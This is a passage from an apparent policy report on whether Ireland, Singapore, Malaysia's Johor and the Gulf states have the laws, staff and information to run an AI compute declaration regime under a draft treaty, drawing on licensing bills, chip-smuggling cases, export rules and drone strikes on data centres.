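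Both sides have a point. The Facebook transfer case took ten years from a complaint in 2013, but two references to the EU's highest court account for much of that time. The first three cases in the table are harder to excuse as slowness, because the DPC had finished its work and its counterparts thought the result too lenient. The TikTok decision suggests that this disagreement narrowed later, though it's unclear from one case whether the DPC had become stricter or its counterparts had become more satisfied with its reasoning. Collecting fines takes even longer, because companies can appeal and an Irish court has to confirm each fine.

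Even so, the ICCL wanted the AI Office to be like the DPC: independent, with its own budget and enough technical experts, according to RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*. The plan at the time was to put the office inside the enterprise department, but the 2026 statute made it independent.

### What Ireland has and what it lacks for compute

Of the four parts of implementation capacity, staffing looks the least worrying. If each of the 72 buildings counted as one declared site and got one visit a year, the regime would need about 23 people under the staffing formula. The real number of sites could be lower, since many buildings may have no AI cluster, or higher, since some house several operators. Either way, Ireland added about 170 people to its data protection authority in nine years, so it can find two dozen for a compute regime. It would have to start hiring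 early to meet the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline.

Ireland lacks the legal powers to run a compute declaration regime today, but it could probably create them quickly. Its 2026 AI statute passed in about a month without amendment, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). However, that statute implemented EU rules that already bound Ireland, and a new duty on the country's largest investors might face more opposition.

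Technical skill is more uneven across the Irish bodies. EirGrid's engineers can assess an operator's model of its own power demand, which would help with odd meter readings. Judging whether two rooms of servers form one cluster takes different expertise, and none of the bodies has that job now. The DPC's growth is only partly reassuring on this point, since many of the staff it needed were lawyers and investigators.

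Information is the biggest gap, because Ireland would depend on operators and foreign suppliers for everything about the chips.

The DPC's delays were harder for other countries to correct than its leniency, because the European board could toughen a draft decision but had little to vote on until the DPC produced one. In an emergency, the GDPR lets another country's authority act on its own territory for up to three months, and Norway used this power in 2023 to restrict Meta's advertising there. But another country could not unilaterally send its officials into a data hall in Dublin. A compute treaty would therefore need to set deadlines for the host and let the international body act when the host misses one.

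Checking a declaration should be quicker than a GDPR inquiry, because counting chips takes far less legal judgment than deciding whether Facebook may rely on a contract to show targeted advertisements. But the DPC could take years over a case and still reach a useful decision, while an Irish compute authority that took six months to resolve a suspicious declaration would be far too late to stop a six-day training run.

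## Singapore, Johor and the regulators on each side of the border

Singapore and Johor are close to being one data center market, but the governments of Singapore, Malaysia and the state of Johor each control part of it. In Ireland, a single national government could set up the whole compute register. From 2019 to 2022, Singapore stopped approving new data centers because they needed scarce land and a lot of electricity. Cloud companies and developers built in Johor instead, and have kept building there since Singapore began approving selected projects again, according to Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*. A register covering only Singapore would now miss about half of the combined operating capacity of Singapore and Johor.

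### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

Johor has caught up with Singapore in live data-center capacity. The property consultancy Knight Frank counts 1,118 megawatts of live IT capacity in Singapore and 1,110 in Johor, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) gives a higher figure for Singapore, more than 1,600 megawatts, in *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). That total includes 200 megawatts that the government awarded to four operators only in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The remaining difference of about 300 megawatts may be data centers that companies run for themselves, which a property consultancy has less reason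 to count.

Estimates of Johor's future capacity vary much more. Knight Frank lists 8,542 megawatts in addition to what is live. JLL, another property consultancy, estimates about 7,000 megawatts including operating sites, according to BTW Media. With live capacity included, Knight Frank's total would be about 9,650 megawatts, around 2,650 more than JLL's.

One campus could account for half of that gap. In August 2026 the Malaysian infrastructure company YTL Power and the state-owned developer JLand announced a site in Johor that could reach 1,300 to 1,500 megawatts, according to w.media's *YTL Power and JLand to partner* (2026). Consultancies rely largely on judgment to decide whether to include a project at that stage.

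The two consultancies agree more closely on the small share of capacity already operating. JLL describes its 7,000 megawatts as an eightfold rise, which implies almost 900 megawatts today, or one-eighth of the total. Knight Frank's numbers give a little under one-eighth. Neither report divides the rest into megawatts under construction and megawatts only planned, but Kamil's *No More Approvals For Tier 1 And Tier 2 Data Centres* (2025) gives a breakdown by project. Of the 51 projects Johor had approved by November 2025, 17 were operating and 11 were under construction. The remaining 23 had apparently not broken ground.

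Even live capacity overstates use. In December 2024, 38 data center projects across Malaysia had supply agreements for up to 5,900 megawatts but were drawing 405 megawatts, or 7% of that. The draw must be higher now because many more halls have opened. An authority in Johor could therefore start with a small register, but would have to expand it quickly.

### What Singapore learns when it licenses a data center

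Singapore's parliament passed the *Digital Infrastructure Bill* on October 7, 2026. The bill requires anyone who operates a new or existing data center with at least 3 megawatts of IT load to hold a licence from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's telecoms and media regulator. Major operators must have their licences by mid-2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*, and the government will settle the detailed rules from 2027.

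IMDA can allocate scarce capacity by competition, or directly to companies whose business it considers valuable to Singapore. It must consider the applicant's experience and the site's energy and water efficiency. It can also consider where the electricity comes from and what the company will do for the economy, and must consult the Economic Development Board (EDB), the investment promotion agency, on the latter. The licence fixes the site's IT load and can include as conditions the investment, jobs or research that the company promised in its bid.

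After that, the operator must send IMDA regular reports and notify it within seven days if anyone acquires 5% or more of the operator's shares or votes. The bill has sections on entering premises, false statements and protecting informers, all of which a compute authority would need.

IMDA will therefore know which company runs each large site, who owns that company and how much power the machines can use. But the bill doesn't require anyone to report the chips. The only routine data described in The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback* are sustainability measures.

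The bill also defines an operator differently from how a compute treaty would. The licence goes to whoever has the greatest control over a site's operating, maintenance and environmental policies. In a rented hall, that would usually be the landlord, while the tenant runs the cluster. Singapore would need a second definition to cover the tenant.

At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a site just under the 3-megawatt licensing threshold could hold nearly 2,400 H100s. Those chips could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days. The bill also exempts government data centers and university and polytechnic data centers dedicated to research. A treaty with a threshold of 16 H100s would cover many of these exempt sites.

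Even so, IMDA might be able to collect chip data without going back to parliament. It can attach any conditions it chooses to a licence and change them later, normally after giving the operator at least 28 days to comment. Operators could object that the law is about energy use and resilience, so a chip inventory is outside its purpose. The bill also lets the government set efficiency standards for equipment inside a data center, including equipment that a customer installed. MDDI says such standards may follow consultation. To comply, an operator would have to know what its customers had installed.

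The bill would be less useful for finding undeclared clusters. If IMDA suspects that a building is an unlicensed data center, it can demand information, but the recipient may withhold anything a contract requires it to keep secret. Confidentiality clauses are common between landlords and tenants, so a compute statute would need to override them. The maximum fine for running a site without a licence is S$100,000, plus S$10,000 for each further day after conviction. That is also small compared with the roughly $75 million that 2,400 H100s would have cost in 2025, and it would hurt an operator far less than losing a licence.

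### Singapore Customs and the server case

IMDA deals with buildings, and Singapore Customs deals with goods that cross the border. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires exporters to get a permit from Customs before sending listed military and dual-use goods abroad, and it also covers goods that only pass through Singapore. These export controls don't cover a server that stays in a Singaporean data hall. The US limits on AI chips are American law, and the best-known case involving those chips in Singapore is a fraud case.

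The police have been investigating 22 people and companies since February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The investigation followed an anonymous tip-off, The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three managers of the Aperia group of companies told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, then went to Malaysia.

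Prosecutors charged the first three people in February 2025, a fourth in April 2026 and four companies that July. On November 12, 2026, they brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and charged two more companies. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that those two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million in total. The cases are still pending, and Shi and the two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that the lawyers for Aperia's former chief executive and its three companies said they would contest every charge.

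The authorities don't claim that all 917 servers had AI chips, and the price suggests that many didn't have a full set. At 2025 prices, $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s, enough for 400 servers with eight each. But even 3,200 chips in one cluster would be far above any threshold in the treaty proposals.

Singapore has shown that it can pursue such a case for a long time, and the police have seized about S$1 million and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. The case is less encouraging about detection, because the alleged scheme had been going on for about 15 months before the first charges, and the authorities learned of it from an informer, not by comparing records. The alleged lies were told to suppliers, so this kind of fraud charge would not apply to a buyer who told suppliers the truth and then sent the chips to an undeclared cluster. A declaration law would make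 it an offence to mislead the government itself.

Sales records can also mislead about where chips are. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, more than any country except the United States, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. But a minister told parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered to Singapore were less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. An authority that built its register from invoices would list many chips that were never in Singapore, so it needs delivery addresses.

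### One project's approval in Johor

No single Malaysian body follows a data-center project from start to finish. The trade and digital ministers co-chair a federal Data Centre Task Force, which studies problems caused by the industry's growth, such as power and water demand, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) handles chip permits, and the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) records approved investments and passes official notices to operators. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, supplies the power. Johor's government decides whether a project can be built on a particular site.

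Johor's state government has an interest in the YTL campus, a project that its own committee has to vet. YTL Power agreed to acquire about 145 acres in a technology park that JLand is developing, with an option on 400 more. JLand belongs to Johor Corporation, which manages assets for the state government.

The state's committee reviews each proposal's electricity source, power and water demand, planning zone and the limits of the local utilities. Malay Mail reports that Johor's planning department coordinates the review with the state's technical agencies, and that the checks also cover noise, heat and disaster risk. Kamil reports that new applications go through five levels of vetting. The park is in one of the state's preferred zones for data centers, which probably helps YTL.

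Tenaga is building a 500-kilovolt substation at the park, and supply agreements will set the maximum power demand. Once the halls are open, tenants can bring in their own servers. Malaysia requires a permit to export AI chips or move them through the country, but not to import them.

A declaration could be added at several of these points:

| Stage | Body involved | What it can see now | What a declaration law could add |
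|---|---|---|---|
| Land and planning | Johor's committee and planning department | Developer, site, power and water plans | A duty on the landlord to report its tenants |
| Power supply | Tenaga Nasional | Maximum demand, then actual use | A right for the compute authority to see both |
| Chip import | Customs | Ordinary import papers | A permit listing the chips, their owner and the hall they are going to |
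| Tenant switches on a cluster | None | Nothing routine about the chips | The declaration itself, with serial numbers and connections |
| Chips leave Malaysia | MITI and Customs | Export permit and papers | A matching change to the register |

The planning stage is too early for a chip count, because a developer may not have tenants yet and the chips may not exist. But it is the best time to make the developer accept duties as a landlord, because the developer still needs the state's consent. An import permit would probably add the most information for the least work, because customs already handles the goods and AI servers make up a small share of shipments.

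Even if imports required a permit, the authority would need a declaration when a cluster is switched on, because a tenant can connect two small clusters, or move servers to another hall, without importing anything. Johor's state government would find this hard to do alone, because it can refuse to approve a building, but the federal government controls the chip permits and customs records.

### What the hosts have refused

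Both countries have turned data centers away. Singapore's moratorium, the clearest case, stopped approvals for about three years while demand was strong. Its government is still selective. Tan Kiat How, the minister in charge of the new law, told parliament, "We are not seeking to attract every megawatt of data centre capacity we can." The four operators that won capacity in August 2026 had to accept a stricter efficiency requirement than the winners in 2023.

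Johor said in November 2025 that it would no longer approve Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers because they use too much water. State officials said they use about 200 times as much as Tier 3 and 4 sites, and up to 50 million liters a day. These numbers are hard to believe. AMRO, an economic research body for East and Southeast Asia, estimates that a 100-megawatt data center with water-intensive cooling uses about 4.2 million liters a day. At that rate, a site using 50 million liters a day would have a capacity of nearly 1,200 megawatts, more than all of Johor's live capacity.

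Tiers normally grade data centers on reliability, not on how much water they use. Large commercial operators usually want Tier 3 or 4 reliability anyway, so Johor's ban on lower tiers may have lost it little investment. The state's rule that new sites must use reclaimed water seems more demanding, because it adds costs to projects that Johor wants.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that the federal government had also limited approvals of non-AI data centers for one to two years because of their electricity and water needs, while AI projects kept their priority. Malaysia can therefore reject investors, but it has used that power to favor the hardware that a compute treaty would regulate.

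All of these refusals were about land, water or power, which local residents also need. They are good evidence that the planning bodies work, but weaker evidence that a government would turn away a large AI tenant for filing a faulty chip declaration.

### Malaysia's permit for moving AI chips

Malaysia has one rule aimed at the chips themselves. On July 14, 2025, MITI announced that all exports, transhipment and transit of high-performance US-made AI chips would need a permit from that day (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). The legal text is narrower than the announcement.

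MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) requires anyone planning to export AI chips from Malaysia or move them through it to give the Strategic Trade Secretariat 30 days' notice if they know or reasonably suspect the chips are for a "restricted activity". The Strategic Trade Act 2010 defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do. If the authorities allow the shipment, the exporter then applies for the permit, attaching a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's classification of the product.

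Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also describes the rule as a catch-all tied to such weapons. An exporter shipping servers to an ordinary cloud company in China could argue that it had no reason to suspect a link to weapons and so did not have to give notice. MITI has since treated the permit as compulsory for every such shipment in its statements, and a cautious company would apply, though it is unclear who would win in court.

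The directive's technical definition would be useful to a compute authority. It measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840. The main threshold is 4,800, about 30% of the H100's score. Data-center chips with lower scores can also qualify if their performance per unit of area is high enough. The definition explicitly includes tensor processing units, Google's type of AI chip, and covers servers that contain any qualifying chip. A declaration law could copy all of this and would then need only a rule for deciding which chips form a cluster.

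Malaysia's 30-day notice period is also longer than the 14 days the MIRI draft requires before anyone moves chips. But the directive covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. An operator can import servers, move them between Malaysian data halls and rent them to a customer abroad without notifying the secretariat.

### The Speedmatrix case

Speedmatrix is a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. The shipments all arrived before the permit rule began.

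The New York Times also reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a YTL data center in Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba had provided financing and held Speedmatrix's IT equipment as security, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. YTL called reports that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

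If the reports are right, YTL had the building, Speedmatrix had the machines, an Alibaba subsidiary had a claim on them and Alibaba used them. Speedmatrix would file the compute declaration, since it ran the cluster. As long as the chips stayed in Johor, none of the four would have needed a Malaysian permit for this arrangement.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 12, 2026 that if a company buys chips for its own use in a data center, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The next day his ministry, MITI, said it was checking with Customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. MITI also said its officers had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but that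 these visits were part of regular monitoring and had not cleared the company. Later in November, Johari referred a question about a police investigation to the home minister.

As far as public reporting shows, Malaysia has not prosecuted anyone, seized chips or refused a permit under the 2025 rule. That doesn't prove exporters obey it. Johari has said some tenants rented space, imported chips and then re-exported them, though he didn't say whether this was before or after the rule took effect.

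The main obstacle appears to be a lack of information. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on December 1, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the US government for a list of buyers so that officials could create records and check whether the equipment had gone elsewhere. Import papers should name an importer, but if nobody distinguishes AI servers from other computers when they arrive, Customs would have to search old entries to find them.

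Companies hold some of the missing information. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to tell it something about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysia has no such requirement, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1,400 megawatts serves the Chinese market. Under the US rule of November 2026, operators that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China have until about mid-February to get a US licence. The US government may then know more about some tenants in Johor than Malaysia does.

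### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia intends to close part of the gap with a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill. The Digital Ministry is drafting it and expects to take it to parliament in 2027 if the government approves, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Johari wants data centers to disclose their locations, operators, largest cloud customers, electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, they import. These disclosures would be closer to a compute declaration than anything now in force in Ireland or Singapore.

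The plan is tied to American export controls, however. Johari says that data centers will have to declare only GPUs subject to those controls, so an operator using only Chinese-made chips might have nothing to declare. If the law were limited literally to GPUs, it would also miss tensor processing units, which the 2025 directive includes. A treaty would need to define the chips it covers by their performance, regardless of where they were made.

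Johari also has not said whether operators must give chip models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out. Without those details or inspections, the government would have to rely mostly on power use to check a declaration. Power use is an even rougher guide when the chip model is unknown, because a newer B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and an H100 at 700.

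A separate proposal would make operators pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use only half of it. This may improve the power records, because operators would have less reason to reserve power years before they need it, and contracted demand would become a better guide to what is in the building.

The law also has to bind the right companies. If only data center owners had to report, YTL would have to report on Speedmatrix's machines. Having the tenant declare its chips and the landlord confirm who the tenant is would be simpler. An analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research has suggested a secure reporting channel so that companies can do this without exposing commercial secrets.

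### Staff, and records on both sides of the strait

Neither country has said how many people would do this work. MDDI's announcement of the licensing law gives no staff numbers for IMDA, and MITI's directive gives none for the Strategic Trade Secretariat. Reports on Johor's committee list its chairs and departments but not the number of officials who examine applications.

The staffing formula gives a rough estimate of how many people an authority would need. Singapore has about 70 data centers and would need about 22 people if each center made one declaration and received one visit a year. Malaysia had approved 117 projects by November 2026, and 55 were operating, according to Johari. On the same assumptions, Malaysia would need about 20 people for those 55 and 30 for all 117. If each of the 55 buildings had three declaring tenants but still received only one visit, the number would rise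 only from 20 to about 24.

Singapore's law lets IMDA use officers on loan from other public bodies, so IMDA could borrow customs investigators or cybersecurity specialists while it trained its own. A Malaysian ministry already visits data centers, though it hasn't published what its officers check there.

The two countries could also save each other work. Singapore is investigating whether servers exported to Malaysia later went elsewhere, contrary to the exporters' declarations. Malaysian officers can check whether the machines are still in Johor. Malaysia wants to know who imports AI chips, and Singapore's export records should name the buyers of the servers that came through Singapore.

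Cooperation so far seems to depend on individual requests. Singapore said on November 12 that it had received limited information or assistance from the United States in its 2025 investigation. The following day Anwar said that Malaysia had received no formal request from either country about Megaspeed, although MITI said it was working closely with both. A standing agreement to exchange export and import entries for AI servers each month would avoid some of the delays of case-by-case requests. It would not cover servers that reach Johor directly from Taiwan or the United States, so Malaysia would still need to require its own import permit.

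## The Gulf states, where the government is often the operator

Malaysian officials don't know who imports AI chips. Gulf governments often own the company that buys them, so they can find out easily. But they may lack an official who can report on that company, and correct its returns, without the approval of the people who run it.

### Capacity in use and capacity announced

Most of the Gulf's AI capacity is planned but not yet built. Data centers in the United Arab Emirates used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 2% of the national total, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). That is an average of about 340 megawatts, roughly two-fifths of Ireland's figure, and much of it probably went to ordinary computing rather than AI.

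The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, a 26-square-kilometer site near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign partners. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes an executive of the developer, Khazna Data Centers, as saying in August 2026 that builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt halls and that customers would get them that year. In late October it was still unclear how far the work had progressed. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) puts the capacity due in 2026 at 500 megawatts. But Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* (2026) reports that the contractor ALEC also describes the first stage as 200 megawatts,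 so the lower figure is safer.

Saudi Arabia's main AI operator is Humain, which the state launched in May 2025. Its targets are much larger than the sites it is building, as EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) shows.

| | In use | Being built or delivered | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | No confirmed opening by late October 2026 | 200 MW | 1 GW for Stargate UAE, 5 GW in all |
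| Humain | No clear public total | 14 MW of Nvidia systems due by the end of 2026, 100 MW at Oxagon on the Red Sea | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, more than 6 GW by 2034 |

The 100 megawatts under construction at Oxagon are about 3% of Humain's target for 2030. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also set up an AI company, Qai, but no comparable capacity figures for it have been publicly reported.

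Saudi Arabia would still have chips for a treaty to cover from the start. Humain's 14 megawatts correspond to about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each a little over twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. Together, at full rated speed, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 hours. Real training runs achieve about 40% of that speed, so reaching the limit would take about two days.

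### Who owns the operators

The Saudi state owns Humain. The Public Investment Fund holds 51%, and the state oil company Saudi Aramco bought the other 49% on November 1, 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The National Infrastructure Fund, another state body, is lending Humain up to $667 million for chips, substations and grid connections. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. He is also the prime minister and chairs the Public Investment Fund.

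The UAE has similar links, though they are less well documented. Abu Dhabi backs G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed firm that invests in AI. ALEC belongs to the Investment Corporation of Dubai, and state-backed companies generate and deliver the electricity.

These links would limit what a national authority's tools can do. A fine on Humain would move money from one part of the Saudi state to another. Closing one of Humain's data halls would hurt the fund that lent the money for the chips. An official who checked G42's return against the grid company's meter readings would be comparing two sets of records from the same government. That check would still catch honest mistakes but might miss a deliberate omission.

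Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has a regulator that is clearly independent of the operators. The closest Saudi candidate is the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates telecoms. But it also drafted a law meant to attract foreign data centers, and it answers to a government whose prime minister chairs Humain. The UAE has a federal telecoms regulator, but nothing published suggests that it can or would demand a chip count from G42.

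The problem is smaller where a foreign company runs the machines. Under the plan announced in 2025, G42 would build Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, so they would probably have to file the declaration. At Oxagon, the developer DataVolt will own and operate the site, while Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has a preliminary agreement to take up to half of the first 100 megawatts. In both cases, a foreign company would have its own record of the chips, which its home government could ask to see. Clusters that Humain or G42 runs for itself or for its own government would be the hardest to verify.

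### Free zones and foreign law on Saudi soil

A duty to declare everything on a state's territory needs a law that applies across all of it. The UAE has more than 40 free zones, each with its own licensing office and company register. Two of them, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, also have their own courts and commercial law. Federal criminal law applies in these two zones, but federal civil and commercial law doesn't. A declaration duty backed by criminal penalties should therefore reach a company there, while an amendment to federal company law might not. In the other free zones the difficulty is more practical, because a tenant could be listed in any of dozens of registers and the authority would need access to them all.

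Saudi Arabia's proposed Global AI Hub Law, which CST published for consultation in April 2025, would create a harder problem. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), it would allow "data embassies", private data centers that host a foreign entity's data, software and infrastructure under a foreign country's law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement that let Estonia keep data in Luxembourg under Estonian control.

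Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law has three kinds of hub. A guest country alone would operate a Private Hub, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains. Companies would run the other two kinds, Extended and Virtual Hubs. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* lists how far Saudi courts would assist in an Extended Hub among its open questions.

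If a guest country put 10,000 chips in a Private Hub near Riyadh, Saudi Arabia would have to declare them to the treaty body because they are on its soil. But a Saudi statute requiring serial numbers might not bind the guest, and a Saudi officer might have no right to enter. If the guest had also joined the treaty, it could declare the chips itself, though each government might assume the other had done so. If the guest had not joined, it would have no obligations under the treaty, so a state could avoid the treaty's limits by renting a building in a country that had signed.

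Treaty drafters could close this gap by assigning the duty to the state where the chips are, whatever law governs the data on them. A count of chips with serial numbers doesn't reveal what a foreign ministry stores. Saudi Arabia would then have to put declaration and entry clauses into each agreement with a guest country, and it would be much easier to insist on them before the first hub opens. There seems to be time, since the law was still under review in June 2026 according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), although that is a weak source for Saudi legislation.

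### American chip licences

Gulf operators already report to the US government about their chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may receive advanced chips made with US technology. In October 2023 it extended its licence requirement to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, among others, after seeing Chinese entities obtain restricted goods through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

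BIS has since changed the rules several times. In November 2026 it withdrew two earlier schemes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. One was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and which BIS had already said it would not enforce. The other was the 2024 Data Center Validated End User authorization, which let approved data centers receive chips without a separate licence for each sale.

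The 2024 scheme was much closer to a declaration regime than its replacement. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* sets out what applicants had to accept, including visits by US officials. The rules in force at the end of 2026 give Washington less of this information as a matter of course:

| | Withdrawn 2024 scheme | Published rules at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
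| Location | Approval for particular data centers | Licences for named end users, but no published addresses for approved UAE companies |
| Security | Review of cybersecurity and access limits | No specific standard for approved UAE companies |
| Customers | Disclosure of current and likely customers | Exporters must obtain information on the data center's customer checks |
| Reporting | Reports to the US government | No monthly reports for the Gulf |
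| Who checks | US officials on site | Exporters, plus a BIS export control officer in the UAE |

Exporters still need a licence for each Saudi or Qatari buyer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain (Aliyeva, 2025, *US approves semiconductor sales to UAE and Saudi Arabia*). Individual licences can carry stricter terms than the general rules, but as far as public reporting shows, Washington has published neither the detailed conditions of these approvals nor any record of whether the companies have met them.

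The UAE got better terms in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips bound for the country still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Others can apply, and BIS will consider their record and ability to comply.

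The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations. BIS distinguishes between a government and the companies it owns, as a compute treaty would need to, but it also approved G42 and Core42 by name. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or successfully apply to stay on the list. If G42 became a US company, Washington would have a stronger legal claim to demand information about its clusters directly.

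The November 2026 rule goes further. It requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center to have a licence if they know that the data center gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s. Malaysia also uses TPP as its measure. The licence requirement applies even to companies on the UAE's approved list.

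Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter must ask the data center how it checks its customers, and that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a prohibited use if the data center refuses to answer. The rule also counts separate sites as one when a network lets them operate as a single pool of computing power. Treaty drafters could borrow both ideas.

The same rule has an even better model for a declaration, but it doesn't apply in the Gulf. To use the exemption for US-headquartered companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, companies must file monthly reports listing the product, its performance, the quantity, the destination, the end users and each party's ultimate parent company. A treaty body would need to add little to these reports besides serial numbers and how the chips are connected.

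BIS would use such reports to check whether China is getting the chips or using them remotely. A cluster in Abu Dhabi that trained a very large model for an approved American company would raise no concern under BIS's rules, but it could breach the MIRI draft. BIS also shares its records with other governments only when it chooses to. The licences do show that Gulf companies will accept questions about their customers when their chip supply depends on it.

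The US government also has reasons to be lenient with Gulf operators. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. In the rule, the department also promises to look favorably on licence applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. These reports suggest that the outside check on Gulf operators could weaken for reasons unrelated to how well they comply, though they don't show that BIS has overlooked a violation.

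### Attacks on data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region and disrupted several banks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military work there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Amazon's damaged sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

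A Gulf government now has a serious reason to hesitate if it is asked for the coordinates of its largest clusters. For the biggest sites, though, the coordinates reveal little. In April, an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target without drawing on any treaty register. Mike Chapple, an IT specialist at the University of Notre Dame, says in Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that large data centers in general are hard to hide.

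The rest of a declaration would be more useful to an attacker. A list of chips by building would show which buildings were worth hitting. Customer names could give an attacker a reason to strike, if Iran's explanation for the Bahrain strike is true. The MIRI draft would give the whole register to both China and the United States, and a Gulf government might not trust either to keep it from leaking.

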